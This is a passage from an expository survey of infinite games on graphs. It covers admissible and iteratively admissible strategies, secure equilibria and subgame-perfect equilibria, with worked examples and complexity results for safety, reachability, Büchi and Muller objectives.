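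The new strategy is also admissible. After a switch, both conditions hold by construction. Before any switch, there are two cases. At a history of value 1, σ wins in every case, so the player never needs to switch. At a history of value 0, σ can win with some help. With the same help, the new strategy either behaves exactly like σ or switches at a point where σ could still have won. At such a point, σ can only violate the first condition, so the player wins after the switch.

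One change at each faulty history is enough because, with only two payoffs, a player never has to risk a guaranteed payoff to try for a higher one. If her value is 1, she can already guarantee the highest payoff, and if it is 0, she has no guaranteed win to lose. With three payoffs, she may have to take that risk. Basset, Jecker and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond admissibility*, study a version of the asking game in which player 1 gets 2 if player 2 grants a request, 1 if she quits and 0 if she asks for ever in vain. Quitting later is still always better than quitting earlier, but asking for ever no longer dominates quitting, because it gives up the guaranteed 1.

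Neither proof uses determinacy, so the results hold even for objectives that are not Borel. The existence proof for Nash equilibria needed determinacy because the other players had to be able to punish a deviator, but an admissible strategy doesn't depend on a threat of punishment.

### Finding an admissible strategy

For parity objectives, and for any other prefix-independent objective for which memoryless winning strategies suffice, Faella gives a simple procedure:

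1. Compute the player's winning region and a memoryless strategy that wins from every vertex in it.
2. Delete all her other edges that start in the winning region.
3. In the arena that remains, pretend that she owns every vertex, and compute a memoryless strategy that wins from every vertex where any path does. Her own part of it is admissible.

The third step only searches for paths, so the whole procedure takes about as long as computing a winning strategy. The resulting strategy needs no memory. A program that already plays well from winning positions can therefore make a best effort from the others with almost no extra computation.

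Without prefix-independence, an admissible strategy may need memory even where a winning strategy does not. Suppose a player has to visit marked vertices at least twice, and at some vertex she must choose between two paths. The first path has one marked vertex, and on the second an opponent decides whether she visits two or none. If she has already visited a marked vertex, the first path guarantees a win, so an admissible strategy must take it. If she has not, she can win only on the second path, so an admissible strategy must take that one. She therefore has to remember whether she has already visited a marked vertex.

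A strategy can be admissible even if it is unlikely to win, because dominance takes into account every way the other players might help, however improbable. In the asking game, player 1's only admissible strategy is to ask forever, but player 2 wins only if player 1 quits. If player 2 grants a request, she loses, but if she returns the token, player 1 may still quit. Every strategy with which player 2 might grant a request is therefore dominated, and the only admissible profile produces an endless series of requests and refusals. Player 1 can foresee this only if she assumes that player 2 also avoids dominated strategies. The repeated elimination of dominated strategies starts from this assumption.

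## What survives when dominated strategies are eliminated repeatedly?

If a player expects the others to avoid dominated strategies, she has fewer cases to consider, and more of her own strategies may turn out to be dominated. Berwanger gives an example in which each deletion leads to the next. Three players choose at the same time: player 1 picks T or B, player 2 picks L or R, and player 3 picks X or Y. The payoffs are:

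| | L and X | R and X | L and Y | R and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (1,0,1) | (1,1,0) | (1,0,1) | (0,1,0) |
| B | (1,1,1) | (0,0,1) | (1,1,1) | (1,0,0) |

At first, only player 3 can eliminate a strategy. She eliminates Y because X is never worse for her and is better if the others choose B and R. Player 1 can't yet eliminate T or B, because against R she needs T if player 3 chooses X and B if player 3 chooses Y. Once Y is eliminated, T dominates B. Player 2 needs R against T and L against B, so she can eliminate L only after B is eliminated. This leaves the profile T, R and X, with payoffs (1,1,0).

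Player 3 makes the first deletion and ends up as the only loser. Everybody would have won with the profile (B, L, X), which is also a Nash equilibrium. This profile does not survive because, once Y is gone, B can only hurt player 1, who would lose with it if player 2 chose R.

### The stages and their limit

Stage 0 contains every strategy of every player. Between stages, all players simultaneously delete any of their remaining strategies that is dominated by another of their remaining strategies. They compare strategies only against the other players' remaining strategies. A strategy is iteratively admissible if it survives every stage.

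In an infinite game, some of the surviving strategies might still dominate others even after infinitely many stages of elimination. Berwanger's general definition therefore continues the elimination from the strategies that survive all the finite stages, until no player can eliminate any more. An endless chain of strategies, each dominated by the next, could also leave a player with no strategy at all.

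Boolean objectives avoid these problems. Berwanger proved that his existence results hold at every stage and that the process does not stall. If the objectives are omega-regular, the process ends after finitely many rounds, every player has at least one surviving strategy, and the surviving strategies form a regular set.

We can again use values to find what survives, but they now depend on the stage of elimination. A player's value is 1 if one of her remaining strategies wins against all the others' remaining strategies, −1 if she wins in no remaining profile, and 0 otherwise. Elimination can change a value of 0 to 1 or −1, but it never changes a value of 1 or −1, because a strategy that always wins still wins when the others have fewer options, and a player who loses in every remaining profile still loses after some are removed.

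### A safety game, round by round

Brenguier and colleagues work through a small safety game that starts at q0, where player 1 moves the token to q1 or q4. At q1, player 2 returns it to q0 or moves it to q2. Player 1 wants to avoid q2, and player 2 wants to avoid q3. From q4, player 1 can no longer avoid q2. Once the token has visited q2, player 2 can avoid q3 only with player 1's help.

Let q2′ stand for q2 together with a record that player 1 has lost. The relevant values are:

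| Round | Player 1 at q0 | Player 1 at q4 | Player 2 at q1 | Player 2 at q2′ | Edge deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | q0 to q4 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | q1 to q2′ |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | none |

In round 1, player 1 can still win at q0 if player 2 keeps returning the token, but she is certain to lose at q4, so she deletes the edge to q4. Player 2 cannot delete anything yet, because if she returns the token to q0, player 1 might still move to q4, and then player 2 would not be sure of avoiding q3.

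In round 2, player 2 knows that player 1 will not move to q4, so she can guarantee a win by always returning the token. If she moved to q2′ instead, player 1 would already have lost and would have no reason to keep the token away from q3. Player 2 therefore deletes the edge to q2′, which leaves only the cycle between q0 and q1, where both players win. Player 1 could not force a win at the start, but she now wins because player 2 avoids q2′ to secure her own win.

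The same method works for any safety game. The algorithm takes the enlarged arena, in which each vertex records who has already lost, and repeatedly applies the single-round edge deletion described earlier. After each round it recomputes the values using only the remaining edges, and it stops when no edge lowers its owner's value. Every vertex keeps at least one edge, because its owner always has a move that preserves her value. The strategies that use only the remaining edges are exactly the iteratively admissible ones. Each round except the last deletes at least one edge, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the enlarged arena, although that size can grow exponentially with the number of players.

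An algorithm doesn't need to store the whole enlarged arena. The list of losers can only grow during a play, at most n times, and the values for one list depend only on that list and longer ones. The algorithm can therefore recompute values as needed, using polynomial memory.

### Why edges are not enough for other objectives

With a Büchi or Muller objective, a player may lose by waiting forever even if none of her moves lowers her value. Brenguier and colleagues therefore describe the surviving profiles by the plays they can produce.

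Each player has one automaton per round, with the same vertices as the arena. The automaton omits the player's edges that lower her value and applies the three conditions given earlier for a single round, using her current values and "Help!"-states. After each round, the surviving profiles can produce exactly the plays that all the automata built so far accept.

After the first round, the owner of a "Help!"-state must also have two moves that leave the player a chance of winning and do not lower the owner's value, as computed in the previous round. Otherwise the player would be waiting for help that the owner has already ruled out.

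For example, suppose player 1 can move the token from u to w or x, both owned by player 2. At w, player 2 can return the token to u or end the game with payoffs (1,0). At x, she can end it with (1,1) or (0,1). If the token moves between u and w forever, player 2 wins and player 1 loses. In round 1, player 1 may keep moving to w forever, because player 2 might end the game there with (1,0). But player 2 deletes that ending in the same round, since she can win by returning the token. In round 2, player 1 therefore has to move to x eventually.

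To compute the values for the next round, the algorithm tests for values −1 and 1. A player has value −1 if she wins no play that all the automata accept, and checking this only requires a search for a path. To test for value 1, the algorithm solves a zero-sum game between her and all the others, in which she must keep to her remaining strategies and win whenever the others keep to theirs. For Muller objectives, the arena stays the same size and only the winning condition gets longer. A Boolean circuit can describe a Muller objective much more briefly than a list of sets. If each objective is given as a circuit, the circuit for the new condition also has polynomial size.

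Each player's value at each vertex can change only once, which limits the number of rounds. Brenguier and colleagues conclude that there are at most as many rounds as player-vertex pairs, reasoning that elimination stops when the values stop changing. This is not quite right, because in the example with u, w and x, player 1 deletes strategies in round 2 although no value has changed. Deletions can continue for one round after a value changes, so their argument supports a bound about twice as large. The larger bound does not affect their complexity results.

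### Who can win in a surviving profile?

Brenguier and colleagues define the winning coalition problem: given sets W and L of players, decide whether there is an iteratively admissible profile in which everyone in W wins and everyone in L loses. This corresponds to the constrained existence problem for equilibria. The middle column below lists their results, and the last column lists the corresponding results for Nash equilibria.

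| Objectives | Iteratively admissible profiles | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Reachability | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | in NP and in co-NP | in P |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For safety objectives, the problem becomes P-complete if the number of players is fixed. For Muller objectives, it is PSPACE-complete even with two players, because zero-sum Muller games are already PSPACE-hard. For Büchi objectives, computing the values amounts to solving a polynomial number of parity games, so a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would put the problem in P.

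Brenguier and colleagues call iterated elimination a computationally viable alternative to Nash equilibrium. The table supports this for Muller objectives, but for safety and reachability objectives the problem is harder than it is for Nash equilibria unless NP equals PSPACE.

The hardness proof for safety uses the fact that a player who has already lost can do anything. It starts from a quantified Boolean formula, such as "for some x1, for every x2, for some x3, ψ holds", where ψ combines the variables using "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. The game has two main players, Eve and Adam, and one player for each literal (a variable or its negation).

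Eve and Adam first set the variables in order, with Eve choosing the value of each "for some" variable and Adam the value of each "for every" variable. To make a literal true, they send the token through a vertex that is unsafe for that literal's player, who therefore loses.

Eve then has to show that ψ is true. She goes through the parts of each "and" in turn, and picks one part of each "or". When she reaches a literal, that literal's player can either end the game with a loss for Eve or let her continue, which takes the token through a vertex that is unsafe for that player.

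If the literal is false, its player has not lost yet, so that player's only admissible choice is to stop Eve. If the literal is true, its player has already lost and may let Eve through. Eve must therefore reach only true literals, and the formula is true exactly when Eve wins in some iteratively admissible profile.

Two rounds of elimination are enough for this proof, and W contains only Eve. The difficulty comes from the number of players rather than the number of rounds.

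### Checking every surviving play

A designer may want to know whether a property holds whichever surviving strategies the players choose. Brenguier and colleagues call this problem model checking under admissibility. They express the property in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about a play such as "no collision ever happens" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Their algorithm checks whether any surviving profile can produce a play that violates the property.

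The problem is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary model checking for this logic, which considers every play in the arena. The method behind Berwanger's regularity result uses tree automata to represent whole strategies, and its complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. Describing plays instead of strategies avoids this complexity.

Brenguier and colleagues illustrate the method with two trains on a circular track of six sections. Train 1 starts one section ahead of train 2. At each step, the trains declare in turn whether to advance. The environment can then block trains, but a train that is not blocked must do what it declared. The trains' objective is to keep circling forever, and the environment's objective is to make them collide.

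Suppose train 2 is right behind train 1 and declares that it will advance. The environment can force a collision by keeping train 1 where it is. Round 1 eliminates every environment strategy that misses such an opportunity. Strategies in which train 2 takes the risk can survive this round, because the environment might have let both trains move. In round 2, all the remaining environment strategies would force the collision, so train 2 waits. Train 1 cannot wait forever in front of train 2 and has to keep trying to advance.

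No surviving play contains a collision, even though the arena allows collisions and the environment tries to cause one. Sassolas (2014), in *Games for Verification and Synthesis*, describes avoiding collisions as a goal hidden in the specification. The trains may still fail to circle, because the environment can block them forever.

### Does the order of elimination matter?

A strategy strictly dominates another if it does better in every case. If players delete only strictly dominated strategies in a finite game, the order of deletion doesn't affect which strategies survive. The order can matter if they also delete weakly dominated strategies, as *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out.

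Suppose player 1 can end the game with payoffs (1,0) or pass the token to player 2, who ends it with (1,1) or (0,0). If both players delete their dominated strategies at once, player 1 deletes passing because it could give her 0, while ending the game guarantees her 1. Player 2 deletes the choice of (0,0), and the only surviving outcome is (1,0). If player 2 deletes first, passing also guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1, so both of her strategies survive and (1,1) is also possible.

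The usual reply is to fix the order of elimination. Keisler and Lee (2011), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, define iterated admissibility so that all players delete all their dominated strategies in each round, as Berwanger does for infinite games. This makes the result unique, but it does not explain why player 1 should avoid passing once she expects player 2 to choose (1,1). She deleted passing because player 2 might make a different choice, but player 2 has deleted that choice too.

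### What do the players have to believe?

The economist Larry Samuelson raised this problem in 1992. In a finite game, a strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives every combination of the others' strategies a positive probability. An admissible player therefore rules out none of the others' strategies, but if she is certain that the others are rational, she has to rule out their dominated ones.

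*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) resolves the conflict by giving each player a ranked list of hypotheses. She uses a later hypothesis only to break ties left by earlier ones. She "assumes" something if she considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite, without excluding the opposite. In the passing game, player 1 can assume that player 2 will choose (1,1). She is then indifferent under her main hypothesis, but she ends the game herself because (0,0) remains a remote possibility. On this account, simultaneous elimination gives the right answer.

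They use type structures to analyse longer chains of reasoning. A type is a player's possible state of mind, which specifies her beliefs about the other player's strategy and type. A type structure is complete if it contains every possible belief that rules nothing out and at least one that rules something out. In a complete structure, the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds are exactly those that players can choose if they are rational and assume each other's rationality up to level m. At level 2, for example, Ann assumes that Bob is rational, and also that he is rational and assumes that she is rational.

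Players who do this at every level satisfy common assumption of rationality. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that this is impossible in a complete structure if similar types have similar beliefs and at least one player's choice can affect her own payoff. Each further level excludes some types that the previous one allowed, and Ann has to consider these infinitely less likely than the types that remain, so she needs another hypothesis for every level, but her list is finite. In incomplete structures, common assumption is possible, but it can lead to strategies that iterated elimination would delete, even though we might expect it to lead to exactly the iteratively admissible ones.

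There are several replies. Keisler and Lee showed that common assumption is possible in some complete structures if similar types need not have similar beliefs, and that it then leads to iteratively admissible strategies. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) obtains the same strategies from a weaker notion of belief combined with caution. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) uses only finite structures. Its players believe the others are rational up to a certain level, know nothing else about them, and fall back on the next lower level if that belief proves wrong.

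The impossibility result also matters less for any particular finite game, because elimination stops after finitely many rounds and finitely many levels of assumption are enough. By analogy, the same should be true of games on graphs with omega-regular objectives, but the theorem of Brandenburger and colleagues covers only finite games. They suggest that an infinite game might need every level at once.

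For programs, the outcome depends on how many rounds of elimination their designers have carried out. Two rounds are enough to keep the trains from colliding, whatever the environment does, because neither train will then advance when it is right behind the other.

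## How do secure equilibria, admissible profiles and subgame-perfect equilibria relate?

Secure equilibrium and admissibility correct different faults of Nash equilibrium, and a strategy profile that satisfies one often violates the other. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, the usual remedy for non-credible threats, does not fully agree with either. Some very small games have no profile that is a secure equilibrium after every history, as a subgame-perfect version of secure equilibrium would require.

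### Why subgame-perfect equilibria exist

The existence proof for Nash equilibria works even if the punishers would do better by not punishing, so it doesn't show that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021), in *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games*, credit Ummels with proving that one always exists in games with parity objectives. His proof dates from 2006, and Grädel and Ummels published an account of it with algorithms in 2008.

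One way to prove the result is to fix the players' winning moves in stages:

1. For each player, compute her winning region and a memoryless strategy that wins from every vertex in it. At each of her own vertices in the region, delete all edges except the one this strategy uses.
2. Recompute the winning regions in the smaller arena and delete again. Stop when there is nothing left to delete.

A player's winning region never shrinks from one stage to the next, because she keeps her winning moves while her opponents lose options. In the final arena, she wins every play that enters her winning region, since only her winning moves remain there.

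At each vertex, the players now agree on one of the remaining edges. If a player deviates, the others switch to a memoryless strategy that makes her lose from every vertex outside her winning region. This strategy also uses only the remaining edges.

After any history from which a player is going to lose, the token is outside her winning region and will stay outside. She still has all her edges there, but none leads into the region, so the other players can make her lose whatever she does. The same argument applies to the punishers. If the token enters a punisher's winning region, she wins while punishing, and if it doesn't, she cannot win by refusing to punish.

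In the stopping game, player 1 can force a win at v1 only by stopping, so the first stage deletes the edge from v1 to v2. Player 2 can then win from v2 by returning the token, so the second stage deletes her edge to t2. The result is the profile in which player 1 always stops and player 2 always returns the token.

Other omega-regular objectives become parity objectives on a larger arena, so the result covers them too.

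### Finding one with given payoffs

The construction gives one equilibrium, but a designer may want different payoffs. The stopping game has another subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs (1,0), in which player 1 never stops and player 2 always returns the token. Player 2 loses, but she would also lose by stopping.

Grädel and Ummels solved the constrained existence problem for parity objectives in exponential time and showed that it is NP-hard. Brice and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete. They used the negotiation function, which computes step by step what each player can insist on.

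A requirement λ labels each vertex with 0 or 1, where 1 means that the vertex's owner insists on winning if the token goes there. A play is λ-consistent if every player who owns a visited vertex labelled 1 wins. The other players behave λ-rationally towards a player if, after every history that can arise, their strategies still allow some λ-consistent play.

The negotiation function turns λ into a new requirement. For a vertex v that belongs to player i,

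nego(λ)(v) = min over λ-rational strategies of the others ( max over strategies of i ( payoff of i ) ).

The new label is therefore 1 if player i can win from v against every behavior the others could reasonably adopt, given their own requirements.

The computation starts by labeling every vertex 0. Every behavior is then rational, so the first step assigns 1 exactly to the vertices in their owners' winning regions. The plays consistent with these labels are the outcomes of Nash equilibria. Further steps can only raise labels, so the process stops after at most as many steps as there are vertices. The plays consistent with the final labels are exactly the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria.

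In the example of the two signatures, Barthélémy can secure the money once Adélaïde has signed, so the first step gives his vertex the label 1. Her vertex keeps the label 0, because he might refuse. In the second step, refusing is no longer rational for him, so she can also secure the money, and her label rises to 1. In the only consistent play, both sign.

A nondeterministic algorithm can solve the constrained problem without carrying out these steps. It guesses any labels that the negotiation function leaves unchanged, along with a consistent play that has the right payoffs, and then checks both. The guessed labels don't have to be the final ones, which are the lowest unchanged labels. Any other unchanged labels are at least as high, so they allow only plays that the final labels also allow.

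In the thesis discussed earlier, Brice shows that the problem is NP-complete for co-Büchi objectives too, as it is for Nash equilibria. Requiring threats to be credible therefore does not make the problem harder for these objectives. Deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, as is model checking under admissibility.

### The two-step game under all four tests

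| Player 1 at s0 | Player 2 at s1 | Payoffs | Nash? | Subgame-perfect? | Secure? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to s1 | to s3 | (0,1) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| to s1 | to s4 | (1,1) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| to s2 | to s3 | (0,0) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| to s2 | to s4 | (0,0) | no | no | no | no |

All the Nash equilibria in this game are subgame-perfect. Security and admissibility each exclude some of them, and no profile is both secure and admissible, because player 1's move to s2 is dominated.

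Player 2's threat in the secure equilibrium is credible, because moving from s1 to s3 gives her the outcome she ranks highest. In the equilibrium, player 1 takes this plan as given, and since she will lose anyway, she makes player 2 lose too. Under admissibility, player 1 does not know the plan, so she should move to s1, which does her no harm and might let her win.

If player 1 cares only about her own objective, admissibility is a better guide to choosing her strategy than the secure equilibrium. The secure equilibrium is more useful for warning the designer that player 1's success depends on player 2's goodwill.

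### The stopping game under the same tests

The following profiles of the stopping game are all Nash equilibria from v1:

| Player 1 stops at v1 | Player 2 stops at v2 | Payoffs | Subgame-perfect? | Secure? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | (1,1) | no | yes | no |
| always | never | (1,1) | yes | no | yes |
| never | never | (1,0) | yes | no | no |
| on the first visit only | on the first visit only | (1,1) | yes | yes | no |

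When player 1 always stops and player 2 never does, both win, and neither uses a dominated strategy. But the profile is not secure, because player 1 could make player 2 lose by keeping the token moving for ever, and would still win herself. The profile in which nobody ever stops is not secure either, because player 2 could make player 1 lose by stopping, and player 2 loses whether or not she stops. Player 1's strategy in that profile is also dominated, because stopping at v1 guarantees that she wins.

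Every secure equilibrium from v1 has payoffs (1,1). The only other payoffs possible in a Nash equilibrium are (1,0), which occur when the play is endless. Such an equilibrium is not secure, because player 2 could make player 1 lose too by stopping at v2.

Suppose play starts at v1, player 1 first stops on the kth visit to v1, and player 2 plans to first stop on the nth visit to v2. The profile is a secure equilibrium exactly when both k and n exist and n is at least k. If n were less than k, the play would end at t2 and player 1 would do better to stop earlier. If player 2 never planned to stop, player 1 could continue forever and get (1,0).

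So player 2 always has to threaten to stop, which is a dominated choice, and no secure equilibrium from v1 is admissible.

Whether the threat is credible depends on the rest of the profile. If player 1 would stop on the next visit, player 2 would rather return the token than carry out her threat. In the last row of the table, however, player 1 would never stop again. Player 2 then loses whether she stops or not, so carrying out the threat is consistent with subgame perfection. The threat is still inadmissible, because admissibility does not take player 1's later behavior as given.

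### Retaliation that costs the punisher her own chance

The same conflict appears in the earlier cyclic example, where two players can win together by threatening each other. Player 2 retaliates at a, and player 1 at b, by sending the token to the sink x, where both lose. This move lowers the punisher's value from 0, where she could still win with the other player's help, to −1, where she cannot win at all, so her strategy is dominated.

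No secure equilibrium from a is admissible in this game. Admissible players never move to x, so player 1 can keep the token moving between a and b forever and win alone. This rules out secure equilibria with payoffs (1,1). Payoffs (0,0) require a visit to x, because every other infinite path visits a or c infinitely often.

Secure equilibria can be admissible when nobody has to make such a sacrifice. If both players can force a win, any two winning strategies form a profile that is both secure and admissible. If player 1 has a strongly winning strategy, it forms such a profile with any admissible strategy of player 2, who will lose anyway.

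A dominated threat is not necessarily a defect in a program, because the program does whatever its code prescribes and its designer may accept a small risk of losing to deter an attack. But if the other component deviates from the agreed play by mistake, the program will give up a chance of success that an admissible strategy would have kept.

### A game with no subgame-perfect secure equilibrium

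Brihaye and colleagues combined two of the notions by defining a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium, a profile that is a secure equilibrium after every history. This condition is stronger than being both secure and subgame-perfect. The profile in the last row of the table above is both, but it is not a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium. After player 2 has returned the token once, nobody plans to stop again. She could then make player 1 lose without doing worse herself, so the remaining profile is not secure.

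No other profile of the stopping game passes the combined test either. Player 1 prefers (1,0) to (1,1) and (1,1) to (0,0). Player 2 prefers (1,1) to (0,0) and (0,0) to (1,0). There are no choices left once somebody stops, so a strategy only has to specify on which visits a player would stop. Suppose some profile is secure after every history.

- If player 2 would stop on infinitely many visits, take one of them and look at the next visit on which she would stop. Just before that later visit, player 1 has to choose between stopping, with payoffs (1,1), and continuing, with payoffs (0,0), so she stops. If player 2 returned the token on the earlier visit, player 1 would therefore stop in time and both would win. Player 2 prefers this to stopping, which contradicts her plan.
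- If player 2 would stop on only finitely many visits, she always returns the token after the last of them. From then on, player 1 can get (1,0), her best outcome, by never stopping, so that is what she does. But player 2 ranks (0,0) above (1,0), so she would rather stop, which again contradicts her plan.

Le Roux and Pauly give essentially this proof in *Infinite sequential games with real-valued payoffs* (2014), for a game with the same structure and three abstract outcomes. The preferences in their game are exactly the secure rankings. They also mention a similar example by Solan and Vieille from 2003.

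The existence theorem of De Pril and colleagues therefore cannot extend to subgame-perfect secure equilibria. The new payoffs in their proof take more than two values, and a game with such payoffs may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

A version of the game that ends after a fixed number of rounds, with payoffs (1,0) if nobody has stopped, has a profile that is secure after every history. Player 2 stops at her last turn because she prefers (0,0) to (1,0). Player 1 therefore stops at her own last turn, just before that, and player 2 can safely return the token at all her earlier turns. As the number of rounds grows, player 2's threat to stop comes later, and the endless game has no last turn at which she would carry it out.

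### Which preferences cause the problem?

Le Roux (2015), in *Infinite subgame perfect equilibrium in the Hausdorff difference hierarchy*, shows that this pattern of preferences is the only obstacle in a large class of games. The class contains games with finitely many players and outcomes, where every player ranks all the outcomes without ties. The set of plays with each outcome must also belong to a class of fairly simple Borel sets. For given rankings, every such game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when there are no players a and b and outcomes x, y and z such that

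- a ranks x above y and y above z, and
- b ranks y above z and z above x.

Le Roux calls this pattern the "SPE killer". In the stopping game, a is player 1, b is player 2, and x, y and z are the payoff profiles (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0).

The secure rankings contain the pattern only because both players prefer winning together to losing together. If no play makes both win, or no play makes both lose, the two players rank the remaining outcomes in opposite orders. Le Roux and Pauly prove that a two-player game with finitely many outcomes and opposite rankings has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the set of plays leading to each outcome is Borel. Under this Borel condition, a game in which the players cannot both win, or cannot both lose, therefore has a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium.

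For other two-player games, an algorithm can decide whether one exists. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) allows each player to have any preferences over finitely many payoffs, provided the set of plays with each payoff is omega-regular. Secure preferences meet this condition if we treat the whole payoff profile as each player's payoff.

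The method uses a zero-sum game between Prover and Challenger. Prover announces payoffs and proposes moves, and Challenger can make the owner of any vertex deviate. Prover must then announce new payoffs that the deviator does not prefer to the previous ones. If the same player deviates several times in a row, this limit applies to all the payoffs announced since the first of those deviations. If Challenger makes only one player deviate infinitely often, Prover wins only if the resulting play is no better for that player than any of these announced payoffs.

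Bruyère and colleagues show that the constrained problem is EXPTIME-complete. It remains so with only two players, or with only three payoffs per player. The problem may be easier for two-player secure preferences, which fix both the number of players and the number of payoffs, since each player ranks only four payoff profiles.

### When secure threats can be credible

Brihaye and colleagues proved that a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium always exists when two players each want to reach a target as soon as possible. This is partly because finite game trees always have such an equilibrium, by backward induction.

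In their proof for ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria, they pass from finite trees to endless games by cutting off the game after n steps, for every n, and finding an equilibrium of each finite game. Some profile of the endless game then agrees with these equilibria for as many steps as we like. If a player could gain by deviating from it, she would reach her target sooner, after some finite number of steps. The same deviation would then be profitable in one of the finite games, which is impossible. In the stopping game, by contrast, player 1's profitable deviation is to continue for ever, and no finite game contains it.

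Speed isn't essential here. With Boolean objectives, a subgame-perfect secure equilibrium also exists if both players want to reach a target, or if both want to avoid one. We can prove this using the four regions from the two-player theory, on an arena that records which targets the token has visited:

- In regions (1,0) and (0,1), the player who can win strongly does so, with a memoryless strategy.
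- Elsewhere, neither player can move directly into the region she would like best, and each can avoid moving into the region her opponent would like best. As long as the record does not distinguish the players, they cooperate to reach (1,1) if they can do so without entering either region, and otherwise they stay outside both regions.
- If the token has visited only one player's target, the rest of the game is zero-sum. Outside the two regions, the player who is behind can force the payoffs to be equal, and does so.

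A player who deviates cannot reach the region she likes best, because her opponent never moves into it. The best outcome she can get is (1,1), and the players already get this whenever they can.

This argument does not apply to the stopping game because one player has a safety objective and the other a reachability objective. There is also no similar guarantee for Büchi or co-Büchi objectives, because the same game can be restated with either. Its targets are sinks, so we can give the players Büchi objectives without changing who wins: player 1 wants the token to be outside t2 infinitely often, and player 2 wants it to be at t1 infinitely often. Replacing "infinitely often" with "from some point on" gives two co-Büchi objectives with the same winners.

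A weaker form of subgame perfection restores existence in every game with prefix-independent payoffs. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) describes these weak subgame-perfect equilibria, which only rule out profitable deviations that change a player's choices after finitely many histories. When the payoffs encode the secure preferences, they give a weak version of subgame-perfect secure equilibrium.

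In the stopping game, the profile in which player 1 always stops and player 2 never does passes the weak test. If player 1 changes only finitely many of her choices, she still stops eventually and both players win. Passing the weak test doesn't help much with security, because a component that delays forever is the kind of attacker player 2 should worry about.

### Admissibility after a deviation

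Brenguier and colleagues quote Berwanger's result that admissible strategies remain admissible as the game goes on. More precisely, if a history can arise while a player follows an admissible strategy, then the player's admissible strategies in the subgame after it are exactly the remaining parts of the admissible strategies in the whole game that allow that history.

This follows from Faella's two conditions. They apply separately to each history that a strategy can reach, so the part of the strategy that remains after such a history still satisfies them. Conversely, the conditions still hold for the whole strategy if we replace this part with another strategy that is admissible in the subgame. If the player could force a win from an earlier history, she still can, because the new part also guarantees a win whenever she can force one. If she could win only with the other players' help, they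 can still help her in the same way, with a suitable change if the play enters the subgame.

A threat is a plan for responding to another player's deviation, so a player may have to carry it out while following her own strategy. Admissibility therefore rules out a threat if another response would never be worse and would sometimes be better. But it doesn't restrict what a player plans to do after her own deviation. In the stopping game, player 1 may stop on the first visit and plan never to stop afterwards. This strategy is admissible, although "never stop" would be dominated if the game started at the second visit.

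Brenguier and colleagues conclude that admissibility does not allow non-credible threats. This is true of threats that would be a mistake whatever the other players plan to do, but subgame perfection also excludes other threats. Suppose player 1 moves to a or b. At b, player 2 loses and player 3 decides whether player 1 wins. At a, player 2 moves to c or d, and at either vertex player 3 decides whether players 1 and 2 both win or both lose. Player 3 always wins, so all her strategies are admissible.

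Suppose player 3 would let the others win only at d, player 2 plans to move from a to c, and player 1 moves to b and loses. This is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would also lose by moving to a. All the strategies are admissible, since player 3 might have let the others win at b or c instead. But if the token reached a, player 2 could win by moving to d, so the profile is not subgame-perfect. Player 2's plan makes sense only if she doesn't know player 3's strategy, whereas in an equilibrium each player responds to the strategies the others actually use.

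### Nash equilibria in admissible strategies

An admissible profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating to another admissible strategy. By Berwanger's theorem, every dominated strategy is dominated by an admissible one, which wins whenever the dominated strategy does. So if a losing player could win by switching to a dominated strategy, she could also win by switching to an admissible one.

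The same holds for iteratively admissible strategies. If a player could win by switching to a strategy she eliminated in some round, then some strategy that survived that round would win too. If she eliminated that one later, we can repeat the argument until we reach a strategy that survives every round.

For safety objectives, this implies that a Nash equilibrium in admissible strategies exists. On the arena that records who has already lost, the admissible strategies are exactly those that use only the edges left after the first round of deletion. The game on the remaining arena is again a safety game, so it has a Nash equilibrium. No player can gain by switching to another admissible strategy, so this profile is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Every later round of deletion leaves a safety game too, so there is also a Nash equilibrium in iteratively admissible strategies.

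We can strengthen the first result by starting with a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the smaller arena. If a player uses a deleted edge, the players start again with a subgame-perfect equilibrium from the vertex reached. After every history, the remaining strategies are admissible and no player can gain by switching to another admissible one. Every safety game therefore has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in admissible strategies.

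This proof fails for other objectives because a set of allowed edges doesn't describe the admissible strategies. The players then can't combine allowed moves freely, so the existence theorem for Nash equilibria doesn't apply.

Existence is still easy to prove if at most one player has value 0 at the start. The players with value 1 choose winning strategies, and those with value −1 choose any strategies, since they will lose anyway. The remaining player then chooses an admissible strategy that wins against the others' strategies if any strategy does. The stopping game meets this condition because player 1 can force a win from v1.

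When two or more players start with value 0, each may need to threaten the others while keeping her own chance of winning. Neither Berwanger's existence results nor the algorithms of Brenguier and colleagues show whether an admissible Nash equilibrium always exists in that case for reachability, Büchi or Muller objectives.

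## How are the two notions used to synthesise programs?

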